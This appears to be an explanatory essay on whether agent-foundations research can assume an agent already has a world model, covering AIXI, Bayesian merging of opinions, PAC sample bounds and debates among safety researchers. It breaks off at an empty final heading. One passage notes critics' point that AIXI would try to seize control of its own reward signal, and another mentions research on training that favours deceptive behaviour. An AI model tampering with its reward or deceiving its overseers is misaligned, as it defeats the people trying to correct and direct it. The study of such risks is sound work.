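# Assuming a world model in agent foundations, and when the learning process cannot be ignored

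## World models, learning, and the assumption in question

Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents are and how they must behave. *What’s next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a discussion among researchers in the field, describes it roughly as conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behavior and alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to.

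An agent that pursues a goal needs some way to predict the effects of its actions. Whatever in the agent makes these predictions is its world model. Most agents have to learn their world models, but some researchers in agent foundations assume that the agent already has a reasonable one, leave open how the agent got it, and study what follows. The disagreement is about how widely this assumption can be applied, since only some results are the same regardless of how the agent learned its model.

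The choice also comes up in ordinary AI engineering. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* classifies agent designs along a "learning dimension", which runs from knowledge the designer supplies to knowledge the agent learns. Designers sometimes have a good model of the agent and its environment, but often they don't, and the agent must then work from data and past experience.

### Agents, environments and policies

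Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines agents and environments very generally. They interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment then returns a perception, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action from the history of actions and perceptions so far. The environment is also a rule, which determines the next perception, or the probability of each possible perception, from that history and the latest action.

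Many proofs use a simpler kind of environment, in which the past affects the future only through the present state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a controlled Markov process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function. For each current state and action, the transition function gives the probability of each next state.

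For example, an agent might operate a water pump. At each step, the pump is either running or jammed, and the agent can either drive the motor or flush the valve.

| State now | Action | Chance that the pump runs next | Chance that it is jammed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| running | drive | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| running | flush | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| jammed | drive | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| jammed | flush | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The table specifies the whole environment. "Drive while it runs, flush when it jams" and "always drive" are both policies. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. That holds here because a jam eventually clears if the agent keeps flushing.

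A world model is whatever in the agent lets it predict the results of actions it could take. For the pump, a perfect model would contain these eight numbers or something that yields them. Richens and colleagues use a looser standard, counting any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within some bound ε for every entry. If an agent estimates a 0.75 chance that flushing will clear a jam, its error in that entry is 0.05.

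*World model*, a wiki page from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, also makes error part of the concept. Defining a model as an isomorphism, an exact structural copy of the world, would be too strict because no ordinary agent could hold such a copy in its mind. Even a homomorphism, which may lose detail but must preserve structure, is usually too strict, because a typical model is partly wrong. According to the page, a useful definition will therefore probably include an error parameter. This could be a single number, or a partial ordering of models if some errors cannot be ranked against each other.

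An agent with a world model can choose a policy by calculation. Suppose the agent earns one unit of reward for every step that ends with the pump running, and let x be the long-run share of such steps. If the agent drives while the pump runs and flushes when it jams, then x = 0.9x + 0.8(1 − x), so x is 8/9. If it always drives, then x = 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x), so x is 2/3. Over 900 steps, the first policy earns about 800 units and the second about 600. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the world it is actually in. No policy does better than the first, so an agent that always drives has a regret of about 200 over those steps.

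### Learning a model from data

Suppose now that the agent does not know the table and considers two candidate worlds. World A is the table above. World B agrees with A about a running pump but reverses the facts about a jammed one, so driving clears a jam with probability 0.8 and flushing with probability 0.2. The set of worlds that a learner considers, here A and B, is its hypothesis class. The weights it gives them before it has any data, here one half each, are its prior.

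The agent finds the pump jammed, flushes it, and the pump starts. World A gave this outcome a probability of 0.8 and world B gave it 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to what happened, then rescales so that the weights again add up to one:

weight of A = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

After the first flush, the agent averages the two candidates by weight, so it expects a second flush to work with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This weighted average, the mixture, serves as its world model while it learns. A second jam and a second successful flush raise the weight of A to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for the mixture over any countable class of environments, including those in which the whole history matters.

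A learning process is a procedure that turns observations into a world model. Examples include Bayesian updating, evolution, and gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors.

One of the pump learner's two candidates was true, an advantage that real learners may lack. A learning problem is realizable when the true world is in the hypothesis class, and nonrealizable otherwise. If flushing works in winter and fails in summer, neither candidate is true, and the weights will drift toward A for half the year and back toward B for the other half.

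Blackwell and Dubins published a theorem for the realizable case in 1962. Meulemans and colleagues restate it for agents whose mixture has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the true world some positive weight. The mixture's predictions then converge to the true probabilities with probability one, for events any distance into the future. The world need not be stationary, and it may even contain other agents that are also learning. The learner's total prediction loss stays below a quantity proportional to the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior weight on the true world. This bound is twice as large for a learner that gave the true world one chance in a million as for one that gave it one in a thousand.

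The theorem fixes a policy and compares predictions along the histories that this policy and the world produce together. It guarantees nothing about actions that the policy never takes, which is a serious limitation for agents.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed that a learner who knows nothing about the world in advance should consider every computable possibility and give more weight to the simpler ones. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence x is the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, produces output beginning with x when its program is chosen by coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so short programs contribute the most, which gives Occam's razor an exact form. Hutter gives a bound on the learner's prediction errors. If the shortest program that computes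 the true probabilities is K bits long, then the expected squared gaps between the learner's predictions and those probabilities, summed over all time, come to at most about 0.35 × K, up to a constant. For a world with a 1,000-bit description, that is about 350 over infinitely many predictions, so the gaps must shrink to zero. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, and programs can only approximate it from below.

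Hutter's AIXI turns this ideal learner into an ideal agent. AIXI considers all computable environments, gives each a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits that computes it, and updates the weights on what it perceives. In each cycle it takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. Hutter notes that the kind of loss bound he gives for pure prediction cannot hold for any agent that acts. AIXI is also uncomputable, so the environments it considers do not include any that contain an AIXI agent. Meulemans and colleagues point out that when two such agents meet, the grain of truth is missing and the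 convergence theorem no longer applies.

### The assumption as Altair states it

Alex Altair gives the clearest statement of the assumption that the agent already has its model. He is an independent researcher who leads the Dovetail research group and was formerly a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organization. According to Dovetail's *Our research agenda*, he wants theorems that make the arguments for existential risk from AI precise, and mathematical ways to tell safe systems from dangerous ones by general features of their architecture, such as how strongly a system optimizes or how close it comes to an ideal agent.

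Altair's page on world models says that a typical agent would start with something like a class of possible worlds, receive observations, and do something similar to Bayesian updating. He nevertheless expects that many of the results he wants will hold if one assumes a reasonable world model, which the agent may have started with or may have learned "by a process that is not essential to specify". In this report, the given-model assumption is the choice to prove results about an agent that already has a reasonable world model, without saying how the agent got it. Dovetail's *Ideal agent* applies this assumption to the group's notion of ideal agency. There an agent consists of a representation of values, a world model and a planning process, and an ideal agent need not have learned its model in an ideal way, unlike AIXI, whose definition includes optimal learning.

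This claim is modest, since Altair states it as an expectation about many results, not all. In *About this wiki*, he writes that he wrote all of the wiki at the time of its creation, although it says "we" throughout, and that readers should take its statements about agents as opinion. Only its statements about mathematics outside agent foundations are meant to be uncontroversial. He thinks most researchers in the field would agree on very few statements about it without changes. The given-model assumption is therefore one research group's bet, and evidence about particular theorems can count for or against it.

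The page on world models adds the qualification that agents will have to learn their models, so the models must be learnable from limited data and in limited computing time. Altair calls this a significant constraint. For example, a machine with 50 parts, each either working or broken, has 2^50 states, or about 10^15. At one state a second, an agent would need about 36 million years to visit each state once, so no agent could fill in a transition table for this machine by trial. A theorem that required an agent to fill in each entry separately would therefore concern an agent that cannot exist. Any learnable model of the machine has to use some regularity, such as most parts failing independently of one another. Altair expects the world models of practical AI systems to consist of a hierarchy of abstractions.

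Hutter's article describes the purest case of the given-model assumption, an agent called AIμ that knows the true probabilities of its environment, μ, from the start. AIμ is optimal by definition. Hutter remarks that in the simplest case, a fully known environment without randomness, the unrealistic assumption of complete knowledge "has trivialized everything". That is fair for his purpose, which was to say what it takes to act well in an unknown world. Altair's questions about values, planning and architecture do not all become trivial when μ is known, and AIμ does not answer them because it is defined only by the reward it obtains.

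### What a "reasonable" model could be

The assumption depends on the word "reasonable", which the wiki does not define. It could mean that the model is accurate, in that the agent's forecasts match what later happens to it. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem guarantees this for any Bayesian learner whose hypothesis class contains the true world, provided we judge the forecasts on the course the agent actually takes.

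A more demanding reading is that the model is accurate wherever the agent might go, including states it has never seen and actions it has never tried. Richens and colleagues use this reading in their definition, which bounds the error for every state and every action. The pump example shows that a model can meet the less demanding reading and fail this one. Suppose the true world is A, but the agent is convinced it is in world C, which differs from A only in that flushing clears a jam with probability 0.1. In world C the best policy is always to drive. If the agent follows that policy, all its forecasts will be accurate, because A and C differ only in the effect of an action it never takes. But it will keep losing about 200 units of reward in every 900 steps.

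"Reasonable" could also mean that the theorist knows which concepts or variables the model contains (its ontology) and how they fit together. Suppose one agent's model records only that a running pump keeps running with probability 0.9 when driven. In another agent's model, a pebble enters the valve with probability 0.1 at each such step and always jams the pump. The two agents make the same predictions about the pump, so an error parameter for those predictions has the same value for both. Yet only the second model contains anything that an instruction to keep pebbles out of the valve could refer to. Altair considers finding out which abstractions a system uses to be one of the core problems of AI safety, so he does not assume that a model's accuracy shows which ones it uses.

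Much of the dispute over the given-model assumption depends on which of these is meant. A model that is accurate everywhere is also accurate along the agent's own path, but it may be expressed in terms that nobody outside the agent understands. An engineer may also understand every variable in a model that forecasts poorly. Good forecasts along the agent's path may be enough to prove how much reward it will collect if it carries on as before. Proving what the agent would do with a new goal, or with an option it has never used, requires accuracy off that path, so it matters what the agent tried while it was learning. Even a perfect transition table does not settle whether the agent's goals refer to the things people care about, and two researchers who agree that the table is right can still disagree about whether they need to know how the agent learned it.

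## Why most theory of AI is a theory of learning

Learning theory is the mathematics of what a system can learn from data, how fast, and with how much computation. According to Dovetail, most of the theory in the history of AI has been about learning. One reason is that designers rarely know an agent's world in advance, and writing down what they do know is slow. Another is that learning lends itself unusually well to exact theorems, some of which let us calculate how many examples a learner needs or how many mistakes it can make.

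### Writing the knowledge in by hand

The expert systems of the 1960s and 1970s held knowledge that people had programmed into them. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, and MYCIN recommended treatments for bacterial infections. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, and its staff were still adding to it decades later. Hand-built systems tended to fail on cases their designers had not foreseen. For example, a robot whose map records a door as open will drive into the door after someone closes it, unless the robot can sense doors and correct the map.

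More effort would not have solved the whole problem, because people cannot state much of what they know. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) gives the example of recognizing a table. Almost everyone can do this, but hardly anyone can describe the procedure they follow, so a programmer has no procedure to implement. Valiant therefore defined learning as acquiring a program by any means other than explicit programming, and proposed to study it mathematically, as earlier theorists had studied computation.

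Some theory does start from a given model. In reactive synthesis, a branch of formal methods, an algorithm receives a model of the environment and a logical specification, and constructs a policy that provably meets the specification. Given the pump table, the specification could be that a jammed pump runs again within three steps with probability at least 0.99. Flushing at every step meets it, since three flushes in a row fail with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. This guarantee is strong, but it depends on someone supplying the table.

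Learning also attracts effort and money because it largely determines what a system can do. Dovetail divides an agent's capabilities into how well it can learn a world model and how well it can plan. For neural networks, developers can even estimate the return on a larger investment. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites work from 2020 and 2022 that found precise power laws linking a network's prediction loss to its size and the computing power used to train it. Under a simple power law, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same percentage. A company that can forecast this gain has a reason to pay for it and to hire people who study learning.

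### The first theorems

In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a learning machine that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Its weights start at zero. If it wrongly outputs "no", it adds the inputs to the weights, and if it wrongly outputs "yes", it subtracts them.

Within a few years, mathematicians proved that this rule stops making mistakes whenever some fixed set of weights would answer every example correctly by a positive margin. Let these ideal weights be a vector of length 1, let γ be their smallest margin on any example, and let R be the length of the longest input. Each mistake raises the dot product of the perceptron's weights and the ideal weights by at least γ, so after M mistakes it is at least Mγ. Each mistake also adds at most R² to the squared length of the perceptron's weights,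 so their length is at most R√M. The dot product cannot exceed this length, so Mγ ≤ R√M, and therefore M ≤ (R/γ)². If R is 1 and γ is 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it sees and in whatever order.

In 1964, E. Mark Gold introduced a more general definition of learning, identification in the limit. A learner hears sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess again. According to *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021), this was a popular formal model of learning until Valiant's model replaced it in the 1980s.

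Gold's definition is hard to satisfy. Suppose the possible sentences are a, aa, aaa and so on, and the language is either the infinite set of all of them or some finite set of them. A speaker can repeat "a" until the learner guesses the language that contains only "a", which any successful learner must eventually do. The speaker then adds "aa" and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses the language with those two, and so on forever. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never settles on the infinite language. Even where learning in the limit is possible, the definition sets no deadline, so a learner that takes a million years to reach the right answer still counts as successful. Shafer uses these limitations to motivate the choices behind Valiant's definition.

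### How many examples are enough

Valiant relaxed the demand for exactness but required the learner to finish in a feasible number of steps. In his framework, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner may fail on an unlucky sample, and the rule it finds may be slightly wrong. In the version used in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a learner receives examples drawn independently from a probability distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a rule whose error, the chance of a wrong answer on a new example from the same distribution, is at most ε. The learner knows nothing about the distribution, and the guarantee must hold for every distribution.

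The simplest PAC theorem takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the pump has a panel of 20 warning lights, and it jams within the hour exactly when at least one light on a certain list is lit. The learner does not know the list. Each light may or may not be on it, so the hypothesis class contains 2^20 = 1,048,576 lists. The learner records the lights and the outcome for a number of hours, which we treat as independent draws, and returns any list that fits all its records.

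Call a list bad if it gives the wrong answer more than a fraction ε of the time. A bad list fits one random record with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m independent records with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If |H| is the number of lists in the class, the chance that even one bad list fits every record is at most |H| × e^(−εm). The learner can only go wrong if this happens. Requiring that chance to be no more than δ, and solving for m, gives

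m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01, this is

m ≥ (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05 ≈ 369.4

So 370 records are enough for the learner to pick out a good rule from over a million candidates, even though it has seen at most 370 of the million possible light patterns. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 14 records, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of that number. Halving the permitted error has a larger effect, doubling the requirement to 739.

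A computer may be unable to find a rule even when it has enough data. Suppose the rule to learn is one bit of the output of a cipher with a 128-bit secret key. The class contains 2^128 rules, so by the formula 1,867 examples are enough. But finding the key that fits them by trial could take 2^128 attempts, and if the cipher is secure, there is no feasible shortcut. Valiant argued similarly that if good ciphers exist, some easily computed functions are not learnable. If the learnable classes are as limited as his results suggest, a teacher would have to break a complicated concept into simple ones, name them, and put them in order, much as a programmer does.

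The formula also fails for infinite classes, since it would give an infinite number of required examples. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already developed the tool for this case by 1971. The VC dimension, a measure of a class's size named after them, is the size of the largest set of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For upright rectangles in the plane, it is four. Rectangles can pick out every subset of four points arranged in a diamond, but with five points, any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains whatever is left. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected the VC dimension to PAC learning in work they first presented in 1986. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain that the VC dimension determines whether a class is PAC learnable, and that whether the class is finite does not.

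They illustrate the rectangle case with a newcomer to an island who learns to judge papayas by color and softness. If the tasty papayas fill a rectangle on a chart of the two, the newcomer can draw the smallest rectangle around the tasty ones tried so far. A sample of 4 ln(4/δ)/ε papayas is enough. At the same error and failure probability as before, that is 480, even though there are infinitely many possible rectangles.

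For an agent that acts, the corresponding theorems are usually about regret. In finite environments where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, researchers have designed reinforcement learners, which learn from the rewards their actions bring, whose regret after T steps grows roughly in proportion to √T. If the bound were 50√T, average regret would be at most 0.5 per step over the first 10,000 steps and at most 0.05 per step over the first million. The agent that always drives the pump, by contrast, loses about 0.22 units per step forever.

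### What a sample bound leaves out

The bound of 370 records guarantees that the learned list will usually predict jams correctly for this pump, operated as it was when the learner collected its records. The proof assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as those records. If an agent uses the list to decide when to slow the pump down, the lights may start to come on in combinations that were rare before. The 5% of cases in which the list may be wrong could then become most of the cases the agent meets.

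The theorem also does not determine which of several equally good lists the learner returns. If lights 3 and 7 have always come on together, a list with only light 3 predicts exactly as well as a list with only light 7, but the difference would matter to an engineer trying to find out which part was failing. Even a perfect list would not determine what an agent does with it, since an agent trying to keep the pump running and one trying to break it could use the same forecasts.

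Learning theorists made these omissions deliberately. They defined success as low error on a fixed distribution, which let them obtain results that hold for any distribution and any way of representing a rule. But Altair's questions about values, planning and internal structure are largely about what this definition leaves out.

### Learning from scratch

Somebody chose the pump learner's 20 lights and decided that its rule would be a list of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show why such restrictions are necessary. A learner free to choose any rule could memorize its sample, calling a papaya tasty only if it had already tasted an identical one. It would make no mistakes on the sample, but if half of all papayas were tasty, it would be wrong about half of the new ones. The learner therefore has to commit to a hypothesis class before it sees the data, ideally one based on prior knowledge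 of the problem.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the human brain, and a critic discussed online how much of a world model people should supply in this way. Byrnes presumes that advanced AI will learn its whole world model from scratch. The critic called this a fashion in theoretical machine learning, so extreme that some researchers distrust even a useful hand-coded prior. Builders of industrial robots and self-driving cars never stopped coding parts of their models by hand. The critic worried that the fashion leads researchers to overlook a class of useful designs, such as a network of variables in which a programmer writes some of the probability tables and the machine learns the others.

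Byrnes replied that he had based his presumption on the brain, not on machine learning. He believed that the human world model is in the cortex, which starts from random connections or something equivalent. He also doubted that partly hand-built models would scale. A programmer might supply five million labeled concepts, but the robot would need to add its own for new rooms, objects and ideas. It might then form its own concept of an infinite series and leave the programmer's cruder one unused. It might likewise replace a hand-coded model of human beings, and any concern for people attached to that model might then have no effect. If it instead applied the model too widely, it might weigh the welfare of teddy bears against that of people.

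The critic answered that one node in these designs can stand for a huge part of the state of the world, with the learned detail inside the function attached to it, so the designs do not have a node for every concept. And even if the cortex starts with random connection strengths, evolution has fixed the broad wiring of areas such as the visual cortex, which amounts to a hard-coded prior.

Evidence from the brain supports Byrnes on one point and the critic on another. People learn most of what they know during their lifetimes, but they start with a brain architecture they did not learn. Evolution is itself a learning process, so that architecture is given only if the analysis begins at birth. The critic's examples show that engineers can combine supplied and learned parts, but they do not address Byrnes's worry about what happens when a system outgrows the concepts it was given.

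### What the field is asked for now

The largest gap in learning theory concerns modern AI models, which AISI describes as the product of simple update rules run for millions of steps over billions of parameters. Developers control a few settings, such as the learning rate, the architecture and the order of the data. Researchers know the update rules exactly, but they have no concise theory that predicts from them how a network will turn out. They cannot fully explain why some batch sizes work better than others, or why one network memorizes its data while another with the same architecture finds a general rule.

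The papaya memorizer shows why this matters for safety. Infinitely many functions fit any training set but disagree on other inputs. A learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some functions over others, determines which one it learns. AISI asks which training choices favor helpful behavior and which favor deceptive behavior through this bias. It wants theory good enough to predict a harmful tendency during training, while developers can still intervene. It suggests tools including measures of a model's complexity from singular learning theory, which studies the geometry of the parameter settings that fit the data.

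Some of its open problems concern agents directly. One is to find an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time even when the environment contains traps (states that an agent can enter but never leave) and may lie outside the hypothesis class. Another is to find a simplicity prior that real computers could use in place of Solomonoff's. It cites Vanessa Kosoy's research program on both problems. It also lists the question of when researchers can interpret a model's behavior from its trained weights alone and when they also need to know how it learned. A theorist who takes the world model as given assumes that the results they want to prove don't depend on how the model was learned.

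### A reason for a small field to work on something else

On Dovetail's page, Altair says that agent foundations pays less attention to learning than one might expect because most existing theory is already about learning and learning largely determines capability. Altair does not explain why the second fact matters. The most likely reason is that anything that makes AI more capable attracts researchers and money without help from a small safety field.

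In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, written after about a year of independent work, Altair excludes most specific questions about machine learning from his research. He does not plan to train neural networks or, at that stage, to prove theorems about particular architectures. He writes that somebody should do that work, but that "there are far more people doing that than doing agent foundations". In *Agent foundations*, an essay on the field's methods, he similarly says that AI safety needs a great many people doing different jobs, and that agent foundations is one of those jobs.

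This is a good argument for a division of labor, because one more person usually changes a field of a few dozen more than a field of thousands, provided that both fields are worth having. But it doesn't show that learning is irrelevant, since it would be just as good if every theorem in agent foundations depended on how the agent learned. Altair's essay counts the "initial conditions" of learning algorithms among the known laws from which the behavior of future AI systems follows. If he is right, some of the behavior he wants to predict may depend on which learning algorithm produced the system.

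Dividing the work also requires learning results that establish what other proofs assume about the model. A PAC theorem bounds a model's average error on the distribution that produced its training examples. A proof that needs the model to be accurate in situations the agent never reaches cannot rely on that theorem.

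## The case for taking the world model as given

Agent foundations is a small field, so it might leave the study of learning to others as a division of labor. To show that its theorems lose nothing as a result, someone has to argue that the learning process doesn't affect the answer. The best precedent for such an argument is the theory of computation, which mathematicians developed without settling what a computer was made of.

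### Computation without hardware

Computability theory studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. It dates from the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. One of its best-known theorems is that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H answers "yes", D runs forever, and if H answers "no", D stops. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. The proof assumes only that a machine can run one program inside another and act on the result, so it holds for machines made of brass gears, vacuum tubes or silicon.

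Altair makes this comparison in *Agent foundations*, arguing that once people had the right definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without testing their ideas on physical machines. They invented the first programming languages that could express any computation before they built computers to run them, and they have worked out much of the theory of quantum computing ahead of the hardware. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have developed the theory of computation without inventing the transistor, had they believed the world depended on it, but that Archimedes could not have, because nothing in his life would have pointed him to the idea of a computing machine.

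In this comparison, the learning process corresponds to the hardware. A theorem about what follows from having a world model and a goal would then apply equally to a Bayesian learner, a trained neural network and an evolved animal. Some facts about world models are already this general. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair points out that anyone making predictions from a world model needs a computable one. So no agent, however it learned, has a model that correctly predicts for every program whether that program will stop.

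But computability theory can ignore hardware because all general-purpose computers can compute the same functions given enough time and memory, which mathematicians proved for one formal definition of computation after another. Nobody has proved that all learning processes arrive at the same world model given enough data. Hardware also matters once time does, since a calculation that takes one machine a second may take another a century. The analogy shows what kind of theory Altair hopes for, but whether such a theory of agents is possible depends on how far different learners converge.

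### Removing limits to find the confusing part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defends a related method in *Unbounded analysis*. An unbounded solution to a problem is a program that would solve it on a computer of unlimited size and speed. His main example is a chess program that Claude Shannon described in 1950, which would play perfectly by searching every possible game to its end. It would work backward from the endings, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no real computer could finish it. The computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 47 years later, and its designers needed further ideas, such as a way to skip branches of the search that cannot affect the choice of move.

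Shannon had nevertheless solved a problem that defeated Edgar Allan Poe. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside it, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He thought gears could do arithmetic, where each step follows necessarily from the one before, but could not choose a chess move, because no single move follows necessarily from a position. Faster gears would not have helped him, because he lacked the idea of searching a tree of moves. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who cannot solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is still confused about what solving it involves.

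A second advantage is that the author of an exact specification cannot avoid its consequences by claiming to have meant something else. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could make that claim, because Hutter had defined the agent completely.

However, assuming unlimited computing power is different from assuming a known environment. AIXI has unlimited computing power but still has to learn about its world. Yudkowsky lists perfect knowledge of the environment under "unrealism", along with environments that wait for the agent to finish thinking, and treats unboundedness as a separate category. Altair assumes less than perfect knowledge, but his assumption is also a form of unrealism. The main danger of such assumptions is that results will not carry over to realistic agents.

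Yudkowsky describes two ways for such an analysis to go wrong. One is to simplify away the part that was confusing. For example, we might ask how an agent could build a successor and be justified in trusting it to keep the same goals. The problem becomes easy if the agent can simulate its successor exactly, but such an agent must be larger than its successor, so we still don't know how it could trust a more capable one. A warning sign of this error is that the paper was too easy to write, and the remedy is to state what was left out as a new requirement. The other error is to represent the difficult part with a term that nobody knows how to calculate, such as "the expected value of all the effects the agent has on its own hardware".

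Assuming a world model can go wrong in two ways. First, the assumption can remove the difficulty being studied. Complete knowledge removed the whole difficulty from Hutter's problem, but whether two people with different concepts can understand each other remains a difficult problem even if each has a complete model. Second, if theorists use the word "reasonable" to cover every awkward case, it could become a term that nobody can calculate. A theorem avoids this by stating exactly what it requires of the model.

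### What ties the mathematics to real agents

Dovetail bets that mathematical tools will reveal which general properties make an AI system safe more efficiently than experiments on existing models would. Altair argues that researchers are "lacking understanding of the information we already have", much as axioms settle whether a conjecture is true before anyone has proved it. He contrasts this with chemistry, where everyday observations are compatible with many theories of matter and only more data can decide between them. He believes decades of living among agents have given him enough data about them. He also argues that nobody can experiment on powerful agents, because they do not exist and would be too dangerous to build for the purpose. Existing models, he says, do not show the phenomenon he wants to understand. He wrote this in 2025, and newer models could make that last claim false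 without changing the mathematics.

Commenters on his essay objected that without experiments, nothing ties the mathematics to real agents. One of them argued that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, and that people overestimate its chances because they only hear about the exceptions. Humans and current AI models are both available for testing, and if a theory of agency can't be applied to either, there is little reason to trust its predictions about a future system. The same commenter suspected that computation is unusually easy to formalize, in which case success in formalizing it is poor evidence that agency can be formalized too. The commenter also asked in which respects people and AI models behave like agents at all, a factual question that thought alone seems unlikely to settle.

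Another commenter replied by listing ideas that began as philosophy or mathematics, including Galileo's principle of relativity, information theory and Turing machines. The critic answered that such theories succeeded only after experiments exposed the flaws in their first versions. That describes Galileo's physics better than it describes Turing's theorem, which needed no experiment to confirm it. But people needed experience to learn that Turing's definition was useful and which of its consequences matter in practice.

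Altair's reply narrowed the disagreement. By experiments he means things like training a neural network, not all contact with reality. He says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and that he will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After a little over three years of work he did not have one yet, and he would not be surprised to need a few more. This is a reasonable account of early research, but it means that, for now, the only link between his definitions and real agents is the judgment of the people who chose them.

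Researchers can test that judgment against agents that already exist, sometimes without a laboratory. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who tries to formalize abstraction, gives a good example in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Coherence theorems are meant to show that if nobody can drain money from an agent through a series of trades, the agent must act as though it maximizes the expected value of some fixed utility function. Financial markets are extremely hard to exploit in this way, yet economists have proved that even an ideal market need not behave like a single agent with a utility function.

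A market's preferences depend on its history. Suppose a market contains equal numbers of Apple and Google shares. One trader always keeps two thirds of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the other does the reverse. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If earlier trades have left the first trader with 80% of the wealth, Apple shares make up 60% of the market's value, and one Apple share trades for 1.5 Google shares. The market holds the same shares in both cases but accepts different trades. The coherence theorems implicitly assume that preferences don't depend on history in this way, and Wentworth concludes that theorists should revise them.

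He still thinks ideal agents are worth studying, as the limiting case that real agents approach. People are closer to it than bacteria are, and bacteria are closer than rocks. But he gets his clues about the ideal from real agents. The market example supports Altair because no experiment was necessary. It also supports his critics, since nobody noticed the false premise until someone compared the theorem with a real case.

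### How different learners come to agree

The analogy with hardware depends on different learners ending up with similar models. The Blackwell-Dubins theorem gives a reason to expect this, because if learners' forecasts all converge to the truth, they also converge to one another. Blackwell and Dubins called this the merging of opinions.

In the pump example, flushing clears a jam with probability 0.8 in world A and 0.2 in world B. One owner thinks the two candidate worlds are equally likely, while the other is 99% sure of world B. The first expects a flush to work with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.206. Each flush that works multiplies the odds in favor of A by four, and each failure divides them by four. If eight out of ten flushes work, both owners multiply their odds by 4⁶, or 4,096.

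| Evidence so far | First owner's forecast for the next flush | Second owner's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.206 |
| 8 of 10 flushes worked | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 16 of 20 flushes worked | 0.800 | 0.800 |

After 20 flushes, the forecasts differ by less than 0.00001. From then on, predicting what the owners would do about a jammed pump doesn't require knowing their initial forecasts.

The general proof uses the ratio between two probabilities. Let p be the true probability of everything observed so far, and let q be the probability that the learner's mixture assigns to it. If the learner initially gave the truth weight w, then q is at least w × p, so the ratio p/q never exceeds 1/w. A standard theorem about such sequences implies that, with probability one, the ratio settles to some positive number. For a stretch of future observations of any length, the true probability divided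 by the learner's probability equals the later value of the ratio divided by its present value. Once the ratio has settled, this quotient is close to one, so the learner's forecast is close to the truth.

Blackwell and Dubins showed that if two people agree about which events have probability zero, each must be certain that their forecasts will eventually merge. The result does not require either person's initial opinion to be right.

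The learner doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule either. Any procedure that gives a probability for the next observation after every history also gives a probability for each whole sequence, which is the product of its successive forecasts. A neural network that adjusts its parameters after each observation is one such procedure. The proof holds as long as that product never falls below some fixed positive fraction of the true probability. This is the best mathematical reason to leave the learning process out, since the theorem restricts only the learner's forecasts, not how the learner makes them. But the condition is demanding, and for most practical learners nobody has proved that it holds.

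For a Bayesian learner, the condition is that the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true hypothesis some weight above zero, because evidence cannot raise a weight of zero. The theorem covers only the data the learners see, so two owners who never flush a jammed pump may disagree forever about what flushing would do.

### How much error is possible in total

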